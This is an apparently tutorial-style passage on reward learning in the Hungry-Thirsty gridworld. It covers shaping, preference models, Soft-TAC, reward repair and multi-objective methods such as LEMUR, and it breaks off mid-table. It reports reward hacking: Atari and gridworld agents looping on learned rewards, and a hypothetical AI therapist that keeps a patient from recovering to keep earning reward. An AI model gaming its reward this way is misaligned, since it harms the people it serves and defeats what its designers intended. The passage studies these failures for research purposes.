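Shaping can also hide a need that the reward reflects. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for every step that ends without thirst, and the potential is −1/γ when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. The shaped reward is then 1/γ for every step that starts without thirst, regardless of whether the agent is thirsty at the end. A test that changes thirst only at the end of a step would find no response.

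One solution is to convert the reward to EPIC's standard form before testing it, which removes the false response from the shaped task metric. STARC's value-based form isn't suitable here because it includes the future meals that a drink makes possible, so even the plain task metric would show a response to thirst.

It is simpler to compare whole trajectories. If two trajectories have the same length, starting state and final state, shaping changes both returns by the same amount. The tester can then choose a pair with meals at the same times but different numbers of thirsty steps, and check which has the higher return. This is also a TAC water pair, so the same trajectories can be used for both purposes.

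### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Single-need tests resemble a method that *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used to find a serious error that the agent's performance had hidden. In the paper's gridworld, a goal appeared in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, and the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it. The goal was no longer visible when the agent covered it. The researchers trained a network to predict the true reward from images taken before and after each step of an expert's behaviour.

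They first measured how sensitive the network's output was to each pixel. The output depended almost entirely on the image after the step, although the true reward also depends on where the goal was before it. This suggested that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible and 0 otherwise.

To check, they made images that would not occur naturally. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1, even though the agent had not reached it. When there were two goals and the agent had just reached one, the output was close to 0. With many goals, it was negative.

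Agents trained on this reward nevertheless did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new version of the grid with a goal in both corners, where the learned reward's outputs were badly wrong. Testing only the agents' performance would therefore have revealed no problem with the reward in either environment. The researchers point out that the reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would go to that object instead.

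They found a related shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended on the score shown on the screen. In a Hungry-Thirsty experiment, the learned reward could similarly depend on an on-screen meal counter. It would then change little when a tester changed the agent's hunger but left the counter alone.

Michaud and colleagues note that the method can show when a reward's output changes, but not whether the change would affect behaviour. A failed single-need test is therefore a reason to look for a layout where the error changes behaviour. In a small grid, this search takes little compute with value iteration.

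### Measures for vector rewards

A vector reward should be easier to check, because each need is supposed to have its own component. If the true components are known, the tester can compute the correlation between every learned component and every true one. The learned components may be in any order, so the tester has to try each way of matching them to the needs.

Suppose one learned component is 0.8 times the true hunger component plus 0.2 times the true thirst component, and the other is an equal mixture of the two. If all four states are equally common, the correlations are:

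| Learned component | With true hunger | With true thirst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 hunger, 0.2 thirst | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 hunger, 0.5 thirst | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Matching the first component to hunger and the second to thirst gives a high average correlation of 0.84, but the full table shows that the second component doesn't distinguish thirst from hunger at all. An operator who raised the second component's weight to make the agent drink more would increase the reward for eating just as much.

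The true components can also correlate with each other, because the agent must quench its thirst before it can eat. When the agent travels to food nine steps away, the correlation between not being hungry and not being thirsty is about 0.35. A perfectly learned thirst component would therefore correlate at about 0.35 with the true hunger component, so the tester should compare the learned correlations with the true ones, not with zero.

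Correlation doesn't measure scale, so a learned thirst component that is ten times the true one still has a correlation of 1 with it. But an agent that adds the components with equal weights would then prioritize thirst far too much. Shaping can also distort each component separately, so the precautions for single-need tests apply here too.

Hypervolume measures the range of trade-offs that agents can achieve with a vector reward. The tester trains agents with different weights on the reward's components, records what each agent achieves on the true objectives, and computes the area that their results cover above a chosen reference point. With three or more objectives, this area becomes a volume.

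In the earlier invented example, shuttling gave 60 steps without hunger and 110 without thirst, lingering at the water gave 40 and 150, and staying there gave 0 and 180. With (0, 0) as the reference point, these policies cover

40 × 150 + 20 × 110 = 8,200

If a flawed vector reward never produces the lingering policy, the area falls to 60 × 110 = 6,600. The area also depends on the reference point. Staying at the water adds nothing here because that policy has zero steps without hunger, but it would add 300 if the reference point were (−10, 0).

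Hypervolume can also hide a neglected need. A policy with 44 steps without hunger and 150 without thirst covers 44 × 150 = 6,600, the same as shuttling, although the agent eats about a quarter less. Reports of hypervolume should therefore also list each policy's results for each need. Because the measure depends on trained agents, a low value may mean that training failed, even if the learned components are correct.

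## Learning a single reward

Most reward-learning methods produce a scalar reward. In the standard Hungry-Thirsty domain, such a reward needs no term for thirst. Some methods reward relief from thirst anyway because it helps the agent learn, and others do so by mistake.

### Searching for a reward that helps agents learn

Singh and colleagues searched for the reward whose agents ate the most over one long lifetime without restarts. The best one, (−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5), gives a hungry agent 0.04 more per step when it isn't thirsty. That small difference speeds up learning because Q-learning passes credit back only one step at a time.

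Suppose all the agent's estimates start at zero and it trains on the task metric. The estimates don't change until its first meal, which it gets only if it happens to reach the food before it becomes thirsty. That meal raises the estimate for eating, a later visit raises the estimate for stepping onto the food's square, and so on. The estimate for drinking doesn't rise until the estimates for every square between the food and the water have risen. Under the reward from the search, the agent receives −0.01 after a drink instead of −0.05, so it learns immediately that drinking is better than the alternatives. The negative values also encourage exploration, since any action that has left the agent hungry has a lower estimate than one it hasn't tried.

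According to the travel-or-stay condition, the difference is also too small to keep the agent at the water, even when the food is 16 steps away.

Testing thousands of rewards is practical only in tiny environments. LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), which Zheng, Oh and Singh proposed in 2018, instead adjusts the reward while the agent learns. It estimates how a small change in the learned reward would alter the agent's policy, and how the resulting policy change would affect the agent's score on the task.

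*Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* describes a simpler calculation. Its learned reward has one weight for eating and one for drinking. At each update, the method computes the directions in which the task's own reward and the learned reward would each change the policy. It then adjusts the weights to bring the two directions closer together.

On a 5 by 5 version of the domain, agents trained this way learned faster and ate more than agents trained with LIRPG, with potential-based shaping, or on the task's reward alone. The paper gives these scores only as curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state. The method learned about the same weight for drinking as for eating, which the paper presents as correct.

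Whether equal weights are correct depends on which drinks count, which the paper's description does not specify. If every drink counts, an agent can stand at the water and earn the maximum on every step. If only drinks that relieve thirst count, staying earns about 0.09 per step under the original thirst rule, while travelling earns about 0.32 even at the grid's longest distance of eight steps.

The weight for drinking may also depend on its starting value. The method includes an extra term to encourage actions that the task doesn't reward. This term appears in one place in the paper as a penalty on the size of the learned reward's influence, and in another as a penalty on moving the weights away from their initial values. The second version would tend to preserve a positive starting weight for drinking whether or not drinking helped.

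### Fitting a reward to preferences

Fitting a reward to preferences doesn't require a task metric. Suppose a person compares two 20-step clips and prefers whichever has more meals. In the preferred clip, an agent travels to the food and back, while in the other an agent stays at the water. The learned reward has four numbers, all starting at zero.

| State | Steps in preferred clip | Steps in other clip | Difference | Reward after one update |
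|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Hungry only | 8 | 18 | −10 | −0.05 |
| Thirsty only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.04 |

Training adds up the predicted rewards in each clip to get its return. Both returns are zero, so the Bradley-Terry model gives each clip a 50% chance of winning. The penalty for this comparison, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. To reduce it, training changes each reward in proportion to the difference in steps between the clips, multiplied by the probability the model gave to the clip that wasn't preferred. With a learning rate of 0.01, the reward for having neither need rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.04. After the update, the preferred clip's return is 0.84 higher than the other's, its predicted chance of winning is 70% and the loss is 0.36. Training repeats this for every comparison,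 usually until the loss stops falling on a separate set of comparisons not used to update the rewards.

The update also gave being hungry and thirsty a higher reward than being only hungry, because the travelling agent became thirsty on its way back. A single comparison can't separate the effect of the meals from that of whatever happened alongside them, but pairs of clips with equal meals and different amounts of thirst can. If the person judges only by meals and the comparisons are varied enough, the learned reward approaches the task metric, apart from a constant, and relieving thirst earns no reward.

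### Partial return and regret

This procedure assumes that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in them, which researchers call the partial-return model. The alternative that Knox and his co-authors studied is the regret model, in which people prefer the clip with fewer or less costly mistakes:

regret(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ[V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\* is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from then on, and Q\* is the value of taking a particular action first and then acting optimally. The difference V\* − Q\* is zero for a best action and positive for a mistake.

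A thirsty agent walking towards the water earns nothing on the way, but it isn't making a mistake. The table compares three-step clips, with the food placed nine steps from the water. An agent that wastes a step loses the roughly 0.23 meals it would otherwise have earned.

| Clip | Meals | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Eats three times | 3 | 0 |
| Is thirsty and walks towards the water | 0 | 0 |
| Is thirsty and stands still | 0 | 0.68 |

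With β = 1, the partial-return model predicts a 95% chance that eating is preferred to the walk, while the regret model predicts 50%. The predicted chance that walking is preferred to standing still is 50% under the partial-return model and 66% under the regret model.

A learner that assumes partial return when people judge by regret approximates the optimal advantage function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* points out that the exact function preserves the optimal policies, but Knox and his co-authors found that agents did poorly with approximations. The Hungry-Thirsty domain suggests why. Under the exact function, an agent that stays at the water loses 0.23 per step when the food is nine steps away, but only 0.10 when it is 16 steps away. If the approximation overestimates the reward for staying relative to travelling by more than this loss, the agent stays.

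A learner can assume regret instead, but it then needs V\* and Q\* for a reward that is still changing. It can rerun value iteration after each update in a small grid, but this is much harder in larger tasks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, found regret too computationally demanding and used returns instead to simulate preferences over long trajectories. In a deterministic environment, the return and regret models give the same preferences between full trajectories with the same first and last states. They note that other researchers now measure regret against the policy that produced the behaviour instead of an optimal one, and argue that this can represent human judgement better.

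### Soft-TAC and noisy answers

People also make plain errors. Muslimani and colleagues designed a loss that limits the influence of comparisons the learned reward gets badly wrong. It is a smooth version of TAC, the score for agreement between a reward's ranking and a person's:

Soft-TAC loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The parameter α controls how sharply the loss responds to a difference in return. As α grows, tanh approaches 1 for a positive difference and −1 for a negative one, so the average approaches TAC for data without ties.

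The next table compares the two losses at α = 1. The pull is how strongly one comparison moves the two returns apart in the direction of the person's answer.

| Preferred trajectory's lead | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy pull | Soft-TAC loss | Soft-TAC pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.995 | 0.01 |

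Cross-entropy pulls hardest on its worst errors, while Soft-TAC almost ignores them. That helps if the person's answer was a slip.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong answers don't change which reward minimises the Soft-TAC loss, under certain conditions. The proof relies on a symmetry. If a comparison has a loss of L with one answer, it has 2 − L with the opposite answer. When a fraction η of answers are wrong, the expected loss is therefore

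(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η

If η is the same for every pair and below one half, the same reward minimises both this expression and L. If some pairs are harder to judge than others, the errors give them less weight, which could change which reward is best. The proof assumes that some reward available to the learner ranks every pair correctly, which rules this out. It also assumes that people are right more than half the time on each pair, that α grows without limit, and that the loss is an average over all possible data.

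These conditions are hard to meet. As α goes to infinity, the loss becomes a step function, which has no slope to train on, so in practice α is finite. In the limit, every reward that ranks all pairs correctly is also equally good, so information about the size of a difference, which could be inferred from how often errors occur, is lost.

Both losses were used to learn rewards from the same preferences. The last two columns give the result with each environment's own reward and the p-value for Soft-TAC against cross-entropy.

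| Task | Measure | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | Own reward | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Return | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 | 0.055 |
| Hopper | Return | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo 7 | Lap time in seconds | 277.7 | 270.7 | 276.0 | 0.003 |

Only the racing result is statistically significant. In the other three tasks, both learned rewards fell well short of the environment's own reward, although Reacher and Hopper had thousands of comparisons per person. The choice of loss was therefore not the main obstacle in those tasks.

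For the racing test, Muslimani and colleagues ranked 1,429 pairs of runs by lap time and learned a single weight, the reward for progress along the track, which was 1.0 by default. Training with cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, because the gradients from wrongly ranked pairs cancelled those from the rest, while Soft-TAC gave 7.0. On average, agents trained with Soft-TAC failed to finish a lap with 1.2 of the 552 cars, compared with 11 for cross-entropy. This is good evidence that ignoring large errors can help. But the noise theorem doesn't explain the result, since the labels came from measured lap times and the learned reward still ranked some pairs wrongly.

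The same property could make Soft-TAC fail to learn a rare need. Suppose there are 16 comparisons about food and four about water, and the current reward ranks every food pair correctly by a margin of 3 and every water pair incorrectly by the same margin. Under cross-entropy, the gradients on the reward difference add up to 3.8 for the water pairs and 0.8 for the food pairs. Under Soft-TAC, they add up to 0.04 for water and 0.16 for food, so training would barely correct the reward for water. Muslimani and colleagues didn't test this case.

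### How the means becomes the goal

Tolerance to random errors doesn't help if people consistently judge something other than the rewards in the clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* models a person who adds the rewards in a clip to the value of the state where it ends. Learning from single-step comparisons then gives the value function itself, as in the earlier three-state example, while learning from longer clips gives a mixture of value and reward.

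The paper measures the mixture by a degree of conflation, κ here, between 0 and 1. Apart from scale and a constant, the learned reward is

(1 − κ) × true reward + κ × value

In the three-state example, suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the starting state on each attempt. A conflation of 7% changes the reward for the intermediate state from −1 to 0.37. Under the learned reward, an agent that stays there collects 0.37 per step, compared with 0.20 for one that keeps returning to the goal, even though staying is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

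According to the paper, an environment is vulnerable when the agent can't often reach the high-reward states and can easily keep revisiting a state with high value but low reward. Water in the Hungry-Thirsty domain fits the second condition fairly well. Food only partly fits the first, because an agent that reaches it eats ten meals on average before thirst returns.

The amount of harm therefore depends on what the learned reward can distinguish. If it can assign a separate number to each square, travelling still scores higher than staying, even under complete conflation. With food nine steps away, travelling scores 1.55 per step and staying scores 0.21, though only the difference between the scores matters. The value function gives its highest numbers to the food's square, so the agent still has a reason to go there.

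A reward with only four numbers must give the same value to every step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty. Many of those steps occur close to the food, where the value is high, and the agent can collect their average while standing at the water. If each number is the average value for a travelling agent, travelling beats staying by only 1.55 to 1.48 at nine steps. At 16 steps, staying wins by 1.35 to 1.12, and a conflation of about 30% is enough for staying to win.

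Similar behaviour has occurred in Atari games. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, agents trained on learned rewards played Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung, where it could keep collecting the learned reward for being near the key, which it could reach only once. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him.

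*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also gives a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually increases the time. If the learned reward goes up with each short success, the AI gets no further reward from a patient who is cured, so it gets more by never increasing the time. But the theorem about small amounts of conflation covers only the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases.

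Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a similar loop in a gridworld where the agent must water every tomato by visiting its square. The true reward function rewards only the first visit to each tomato. They simulated preferences between complete 100-step trajectories, 361 at a time, and fitted a reward function from scratch with the standard loss. After 1,800 preferences, the learned function rewarded every step on any tomato's square, and the agent went to one tomato and stayed there.

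The simulated people in this experiment compared true returns and gave no credit for what might happen later, so value-based judgement can't explain the result. They preferred trajectories that visited more tomatoes, but a reward for every visit also explained those choices. Distinguishing that reward from the true one would require comparisons in which an agent returns to the same tomato many times. Adding more preferences didn't steadily fix the problem, and the agent's performance rose and fell from one round to the next.

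In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, the equivalent precaution is to include trajectories in which the agent stays at the water and to add new trajectories whenever training produces a loop.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

The method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts from a reward that someone has written by hand and learns a correction g for each step:

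repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

Each round begins by training an agent on the current reward. People then compare the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Finally, the method refits g to all the preferences collected so far.

The loss adds two terms to cross-entropy. The first discourages any correction to pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. For pairs it ranks wrongly, the second discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the method mostly lowers the rejected trajectory's reward. This suits hand-written rewards that overvalue a means to an end. Both terms weaken as the hand-written reward ranks more pairs correctly.

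A small change can repair the expert's reward (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0). When food is nine steps away, an agent using this reward stays at the water, but anyone who wants it to eat will prefer an agent that travels. Lowering the reward for being only hungry from 0.5 to just under 0.38 makes travelling the better choice. When food is 16 steps away, that reward has to fall below 0.16. A repair based only on the nine-step layout might therefore not lower it enough, so the tester should also collect preferences in the hardest layouts.

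Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with simulated preferences.

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts financial cost ahead of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | 361 |
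| Watering tomatoes | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | 361 |

The repaired rewards produced agents that outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. In nine runs per method, repair was significantly better than every other preference-based method in at least one round on every task except traffic. After the first round, none of those methods was significantly better than repair. The pandemic result is the most relevant to competing needs, because the hand-written reward had left out one consideration. Performance was lower and less stable on every task when the loss used cross-entropy alone, without the extra terms.

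A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a good one. The hand-written reward, however, had to contain some information about the task. When the method started from a random reward, it failed to reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task. In the insulin task, agents eventually got worse if they trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the agents used during the repair.

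All these preferences came from the true reward, with some random errors, so the experiments don't show how well repair works with people. Doubling the noise in the tomato task reduced performance. With twice the noise, for example, a pair that had been judged correctly 90% of the time would be judged correctly 75% of the time.

The researchers also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. They assume that preferences are error-free and based on regret, and that the comparisons cover every trajectory the two policies can produce. The proof doesn't guarantee the best policy. In their small example, the repaired reward leads the agent to a better state than the reference policy reaches, but not to the best one. The next comparison then agrees with the reward, so the method makes no further correction.

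## Learning a separate reward for each need from preferences

A vector reward leaves the trade-off between food and water open, but it is harder to learn than a scalar one. When someone picks the better of two clips, they weigh every need in a single choice, and the learner has to infer a separate reward for each need from that choice. How well it can do this depends on what the person was asked.

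The simplest approach is to ask two questions about each pair of clips, one about food and one about water. The answers to each question are then used to train a separate reward with the Bradley-Terry model. Drago and colleagues list several methods of this kind, including one that collects separate judgements of a language model's helpfulness and harmlessness.

Asking people about each need separately doesn't put the two rewards on a common scale. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the size of a learned reward reflects how consistently people answer. Suppose a meal and a drink matter equally, but people judge food more reliably, so β is 2 for food and 1 for water. A fit that assumes β = 1 for both learns a food reward twice as large as it should be. An agent that adds the two rewards with equal weights then favours food, although nobody said food mattered more.

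### One teacher for each set of priorities

LEMUR, Adikari and colleagues' method, learns one reward for each of several teachers with different priorities, so each number in the reward vector represents a teacher's whole mix of priorities. MO-Hopper has three underlying objectives (speed, jump height and energy use) but two teachers, so the learned vector has two numbers. LEMUR would learn separate rewards for food and water only if one teacher judged clips by food alone and another by water alone.

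Training begins without teachers. An agent explores for 50,000 to 100,000 steps and gets more reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This produces varied behaviour, which is the source of every clip the teachers see.

At regular intervals, each teacher compares 200 to 500 pairs of 50-step clips, depending on the task. LEMUR updates each teacher's reward model using only that teacher's answers. Meanwhile, it trains six policies, each on a different weighted sum of the teachers' rewards. The policies share their recorded experience. After each update to the reward models, LEMUR recalculates the rewards stored with that experience, so the policies don't learn from outdated ones.

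Each reward model has one output per objective, and the teacher's profile is a set of weights that combines the outputs into a single reward. If a teacher always answered according to the same profile, many different sets of outputs would fit the answers equally well. Suppose the profile puts a weight of 0.6 on food and 0.4 on water. The table compares two possible models.

| Model | Outputs for a meal | Outputs for a drink | Meal and drink at 0.6/0.4 | Meal and drink at 0.7/0.3 |
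|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Blended | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

At the teacher's own profile, the models agree about everything. At 0.7/0.3, the separate model ranks one meal above two drinks (0.7 against 0.6), while the blended model ranks it below them (0.6 against 0.8). LEMUR therefore varies the weights slightly from question to question, drawing them at random around the teacher's profile. For this profile, the weight on food would have a standard deviation of about 0.09. In more than a fifth of the questions, it would be high enough for the two models to rank this pair differently.

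Adikari and her co-authors acknowledge that these questions determine the outputs only for weights near the profile. LEMUR can also work without weights. On MO-Cheetah, a version that learned each teacher's reward directly still improved steadily for both teachers, though its results were somewhat worse and varied more between runs.

Before LEMUR, researchers had tried to merge conflicting rewards. In 2021, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof proposed Multitask Inverse Reward Design, which turns two conflicting learned rewards into a broader distribution over possible rewards. The agent then maximises the expected reward under that distribution. LEMUR keeps the rewards separate and lets each teacher choose among the finished policies.

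### How close LEMUR comes to the true rewards

Adikari and colleagues ran LEMUR five times on each of four tasks: MO-LunarLander, MO-Hopper, MO-Cheetah and the drawer-closing robot arm. The teachers were scripts. As an upper reference, which they call the oracle, the researchers trained the same agent on the teachers' true rewards.

They also compared LEMUR with five other methods. One of these, PbMORL, comes from Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

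| Method | How it handles conflicting teachers |
|---|---|
| Naive | Pools all the answers and learns one reward |
| Utilitarian | Learns one reward per teacher, then trains one agent on the average |
| MORAL | Learns each teacher's reward from demonstrations, then uses comparisons to learn how to weight them |
| PbMORL | Pools the answers but records the weights behind each one |
| FPbRL | Learns a vector reward, then trains one policy that favours the worse-off teacher |

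In every task, LEMUR came closest to the oracle for both teachers at once, while the Naive and Utilitarian agents barely improved. The paper shows most of these returns only as curves, but it gives numerical values for two tasks.

| Task | Conflict between teachers | LEMUR's return as a share of the oracle's |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Standard (0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6) | About 100% or slightly more |
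| Cheetah | Hardest (0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9) | At least 90% |
| Hopper | Standard | 81–87% |
| Hopper | Hard | 86–97% |

The scoring favours methods with several policies. For each teacher, it takes the best recent return from any of a method's policies, so LEMUR has six chances and the Utilitarian agent has one. The two teachers' returns may also come from different policies, so high scores for both don't show that any single policy serves both. A separate welfare score on Cheetah is better evidence of a good compromise, because it evaluates one policy at a time and gives two-thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher. LEMUR's best policy scored 4,886 and PbMORL's scored 3,313.

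The Utilitarian agent's failure may come from how it was trained, though the researchers take it as support for the view that merging conflicting rewards harms performance. On Cheetah, the average of the two teachers' rewards puts equal weight on speed and energy use, which is a reasonable compromise, and LEMUR starts some of its policies on almost the same sum. But LEMUR's six policies also learn from each other's experience, and turning off this sharing hurt LEMUR more than removing either the initial exploration or the recalculation of old rewards.

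PbMORL is a fairer comparison because it also had six policies. The next table gives the hypervolume of the policies and the TAC of the learned rewards.

| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, PbMORL | TAC, LEMUR | TAC, PbMORL | TAC, FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 11,000 | 10,900 | – | – | – |
| Hopper | 3.67 million | 2.27 million | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Cheetah | 48.6 million | 49.0 million | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
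| Drawer closing | 2.40 million | 3.03 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Only Hopper shows a clear difference in hypervolume; differences in the other environments are within one standard deviation. The paper attributes PbMORL's lower score to pooling, which makes its model average contradictory answers. This explanation is puzzling when the teachers are scripted. Both scripts compute their answers from the same objectives, so answers that look contradictory become consistent once the model accounts for the weights behind them. Pooling could do more harm with real people, who might perceive the objectives differently.

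FPbRL had the highest TAC on Hopper but a hypervolume of only about 72,000. The low hypervolume may be due to its training algorithm, PPO, rather than its learned rewards. In a separate test on Cheetah, agents learned far more slowly with PPO than with LEMUR's usual algorithm, even on the true rewards.

The robustness tests all used Cheetah. LEMUR still performed reasonably when the researchers reversed up to 15% of the answers at random, and it held up better than PbMORL. The tests didn't cover teachers who consistently overlook something. The researchers also varied the number of questions per teacher from 260 to 5,200, with a default of 3,900. More questions helped, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. With three or four teachers, LEMUR still performed close to the oracle.

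LEMUR's policies also cover only the trade-offs that lie between its teachers. If two teachers have profiles of 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6, every weighted sum of their rewards gives each objective a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. In the earlier invented figures, shuttling between food and water is the best policy only if the weight on hunger is above 0.67, so LEMUR would never find it with these teachers. That is fine if only those two people matter, but the set would have no suitable policy for a third person who cares more about hunger.

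The only test with people used the paper's authors as teachers. One preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement, and each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes. Policies trained on each teacher's answers separately moved in visibly different ways, and LEMUR produced a policy that balanced the two preferences. This shows the procedure is feasible, but the teachers knew the method and the paper gives no returns for this test. The teachers could also skip pairs they found incomparable, so the training data contained no record of where their objectives conflicted.

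### Asking for a preference under stated weights

LEMUR's varied questions come from Mu and colleagues, who have one teacher answer under many weights. Each question consists of two clips and a weight for each objective. The teacher either picks the clip it prefers or answers 0.5, which can mean that the clips are equally good or that the teacher can't judge them.

The reward model has one output per objective. To predict an answer, it adds up each output over each clip, combines each clip's totals using the stated weights, and applies the Bradley-Terry model to the results. The weights can be split between objectives or placed entirely on one. If all the weight is on food, the question is which clip is better for food, so asking about each need separately is a special case of this method.

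The agent then learns a single policy that takes the weights as an input. It does this with an extension of Q-learning that estimates a vector of future rewards. An operator can change the weights later without retraining the agent.

Mu and her co-authors prove that a teacher who answers correctly under every weight can guide learning to policies across the whole Pareto front. But their procedure searches over weighted sums, so it misses any compromise that no weighted sum ranks first.

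They report performance comparable to an oracle (an agent trained on the true reward) on benchmark tasks, and better than the oracle on an energy-management task and a motorway-driving task. The agents are judged by the true reward, so a learned reward can't be more correct. On those two tasks, the oracle must have failed to find the best policy, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to learn from.

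This method makes comparisons hard for a person to answer. Suppose one clip has three more meals and the other has six more steps without thirst. With a weight of 0.7 on food and 0.3 on water, the meals are worth 2.1 and the steps 1.8, so the first clip is better. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the values are 1.8 and 2.4, so the second is better. A script can do this easily, but a person would have to put numbers on both needs and change their answer at the right weight, which is close to writing the reward by hand. Drago and colleagues make the same objection, though they accept that stated weights supply information that plain comparisons lack.

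### Letting people decline to choose

Drago and colleagues ask people only to compare two trajectories, but allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. People may decline to choose because a question is unclear or because the options conflict, and the model deals with the second reason. Drago and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people put off decisions more often as the conflict between the options grew, and another in which people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose.

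Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score. Let f be the first trajectory's lead on food and w its lead on water, with a negative number if it is behind. The scores are:

- first is better: (f + w) / 2
- second is better: −(f + w) / 2
- equally good: μ
- incomparable: λ|f − w| / √2 + ν

The parameter λ is the person's sensitivity to conflict, and μ and ν are their general tendencies to call trajectories equal or incomparable. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With more than two needs, the last score uses the spread of the leads around their average. With one need and no incomparable answers, the model reduces to an older version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties.

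The table uses λ = 1, μ = 0.5 and ν = 0.

| Lead on food | Lead on water | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

In the second row, the scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.83. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.9, so the probability of "incomparable" is 16.9/20.6, or 0.82.

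The last row shows a flaw in the model. The first trajectory is better on food and no worse on water, but the most likely answer is "incomparable", because any difference between the two leads makes that answer more likely, even if neither lead is negative. With two needs, a sensitivity below 0.71 prevents this. At λ = 0.5, the first trajectory is preferred with probability 0.40 and judged incomparable with probability 0.30. With three needs, the sensitivity has to be between about 0.31 and 0.61, and with four or more, no value satisfies all of the paper's requirements.

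### Why training can get stuck

The usual Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference in return, so it has no separate local minima where training could get stuck. The loss for an "incomparable" answer can't be convex, because a convex function is never higher at the midpoint between two points than the average of its values at those points. In the example, the loss is 0.20 both when the first trajectory leads by 2 on food and trails by 2 on water and when the leads are reversed. Halfway between, where the trajectories are equal on both needs, it is 1.54.

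Changing the formula wouldn't make the loss convex. Any sensible model has to make "incomparable" the most likely answer when the conflict is severe in either direction, and "equally good" the most likely when the trajectories are equal. A convex loss that stays finite at both extremes must be flat in between, so "incomparable" would need the same probability whether the conflict was severe or absent. Drago and colleagues show that the probabilities of preferring either trajectory would then have to be constant too, leaving no probability for "equally good".

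The two valleys correspond to two explanations of the answer: the first trajectory wins on food and loses on water, or the reverse. Either explanation can account for a single answer, but the explanations for thousands of answers must be consistent with each other, and training may settle on a set that isn't. The paper's upper bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't shrink with more data. Its procedure for two needs avoids this term by splitting the problem into a finite number of convex ones. The paper leaves the case of three needs open.

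### What comparisons can't identify

Even unlimited answers and perfect training don't fully determine the two rewards. The model uses only the sum of the leads and the size of the gap between them. Swapping the food and water rewards changes neither, so a tester can't tell from the answers which component is which, but can find out with a single-need test.

The experimenter also can't tell the scale of the conflict from the answers. The model makes the same predictions if the sensitivity doubles and every gap between the components halves, so the experimenter has to choose a sensitivity. Suppose a meal is truly worth (1, 0) and a drink (0, 1), and the person's sensitivity is 0.25. The table shows what the model learns if the experimenter sets the sensitivity correctly and if they set it to 1, four times too high. It also shows a similar case where the true sensitivity is 1 and the experimenter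 sets it to 0.5.

| True sensitivity | Chosen sensitivity | Learned value of a meal | Learned value of a drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
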